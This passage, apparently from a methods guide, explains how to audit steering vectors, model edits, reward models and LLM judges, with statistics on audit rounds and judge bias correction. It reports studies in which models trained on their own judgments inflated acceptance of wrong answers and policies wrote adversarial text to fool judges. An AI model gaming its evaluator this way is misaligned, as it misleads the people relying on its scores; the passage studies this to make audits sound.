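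A researcher with one goal can use a measure-and-refit loop instead. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) searches for the best combination of several steering vectors, with each coefficient between −2 and 2. The search fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, uses it to choose the next combination, and makes 400 evaluations in all. The highest of 400 noisy scores is still likely to be too high, so the researcher should retest the final combination on new prompts.

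For weight edits, 60 rounds are too few to detect rare collapses reliably. The original ROME code ruined GPT-2 XL in about 0.35% of single edits, so an audit of 60 edits would have missed the problem about 81% of the time. Checking perplexity after every edit is therefore still necessary. The audit is better suited to more common failures, such as the model not applying an edited fact.

The held-out questions should require more than repeating the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that success fell sharply for all the editing methods it tested when the model was asked whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. If edits will be made in a long sequence, each round should apply a whole sequence to a fresh copy of the model, because success on the first edit is weak evidence of success on the five-hundredth.

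A reward model's scores have no absolute meaning, so an auditor can't compare a score with a measured value. Instead, people can compare each response the reward model selects with a random response to the same prompt. Even a good reward model will lose some comparisons because the random response may be just as good, so the auditor should estimate a win rate. If people rate all N responses to some prompts, the auditor can also calculate how much of the possible gain the reward model captures, as Landesberg did.

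The auditor can then try N = 4, 16 and 64, and compare the winners at each size with those at the previous size. With reinforcement learning, the auditor would compare successive versions of the policy instead. The reward model needs a new audit after retraining, because Wolf and colleagues found that some overoptimization can remain.

In all three cases, repeated attempts weaken the result. A procedure with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has about a 5% chance of passing a 60-round audit. If someone audits it ten times, making small changes that don't help, the chance that at least one audit passes is about 38%. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, each audit must require 104 rounds without a failure, with new goals, facts or prompts every time.

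### When a judge model supplies the true evaluation

An audit of a surrogate is reliable only if its measurements are accurate. Ma and Zhao mention an autonomous laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks, guided by a surrogate's rankings. Outside researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known.

With language models, the measurement is often a judge model's rating. The judge is itself a surrogate, like the fitted models that score some Design-Bench tasks, so an audit that relies on it will miss any errors it shares with the surrogate that guided the search.

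*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how large this error can become. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those judgments. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct both before and after training. Training on correctness instead of the judgments did not inflate the acceptance rate.

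Other judges made many of the same mistakes. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

Selection can cause the problem without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and choose among them by its own ratings. Compared with writing one program per problem, this raised the share that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that share grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. An audit that relied on this judge would have approved many chosen programs that failed the tests.

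The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so it matters less when a model is usually right. When Zhou let the models reason, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

Statistical correction can remove a judge's average bias under ordinary conditions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set of outputs that people have labelled to estimate how often the judge accepts good outputs (s) and bad ones (e). If the judge accepts a share p of new outputs, the estimated share of good ones is

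(p − e)/(s − e)

For example, with s = 0.9, e = 0.3 and p = 0.6, half the outputs are good.

The formula fails if optimization changes the error rates. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Applying those rates to the 94% acceptance after training gives an estimated accuracy of about 92%, but the true accuracy was 20%. The estimate was too high because the judge was by then accepting about 91% of wrong answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a related problem in comparing two models, where a correction that suits one may not suit the other.

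In published checks on steered text, agreement between judges and people ranges from excellent to poor, depending on the task. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o and a person agreed on whether the model had refused in 248 of 250 responses. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), people agreed with a judge 99% of the time on sentiment but 73% on fluency. They saw the judge's label before deciding, which may have raised both figures.

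Preferences between two texts are less stable. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on 59% of comparisons. On the same 50 items, rewording one judge's instructions raised how often it preferred one method's output from 40% to 66%. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), instructions with examples that mostly showed accepted answers raised a judge's acceptance rate up to 29.5 points above the human consensus, while examples that mostly showed rejections had no such effect.

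Checking a judge on a broad sample of texts has the same weakness as checking any other surrogate at random. Even if agreement is high and the judge is right about nearly all steered texts, it can be wrong about the ones a search selects.

For questions with one correct answer, Zhou found that a judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the given one, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. The same change made the smallest judge worse on the coding problems, and *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found worse outcomes on a task that the judge couldn't solve.

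The remedy also has no obvious equivalent for judging whether a text is angry or well written, and a more capable judge isn't a safe substitute for people in making these judgments. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes research in which policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with a separate gold judge, partly by writing adversarial text.

An auditor can avoid much of this by using the judge during the search and people for the audit. Weight edits need the least human work, since a program can check many of the answers. For steering vectors, people would rate the text from about 60 winners, which might also show whether text full of invented names is really more coherent. People also make mistakes and disagree, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out, so several people should rate each winner without knowing which method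 produced it.
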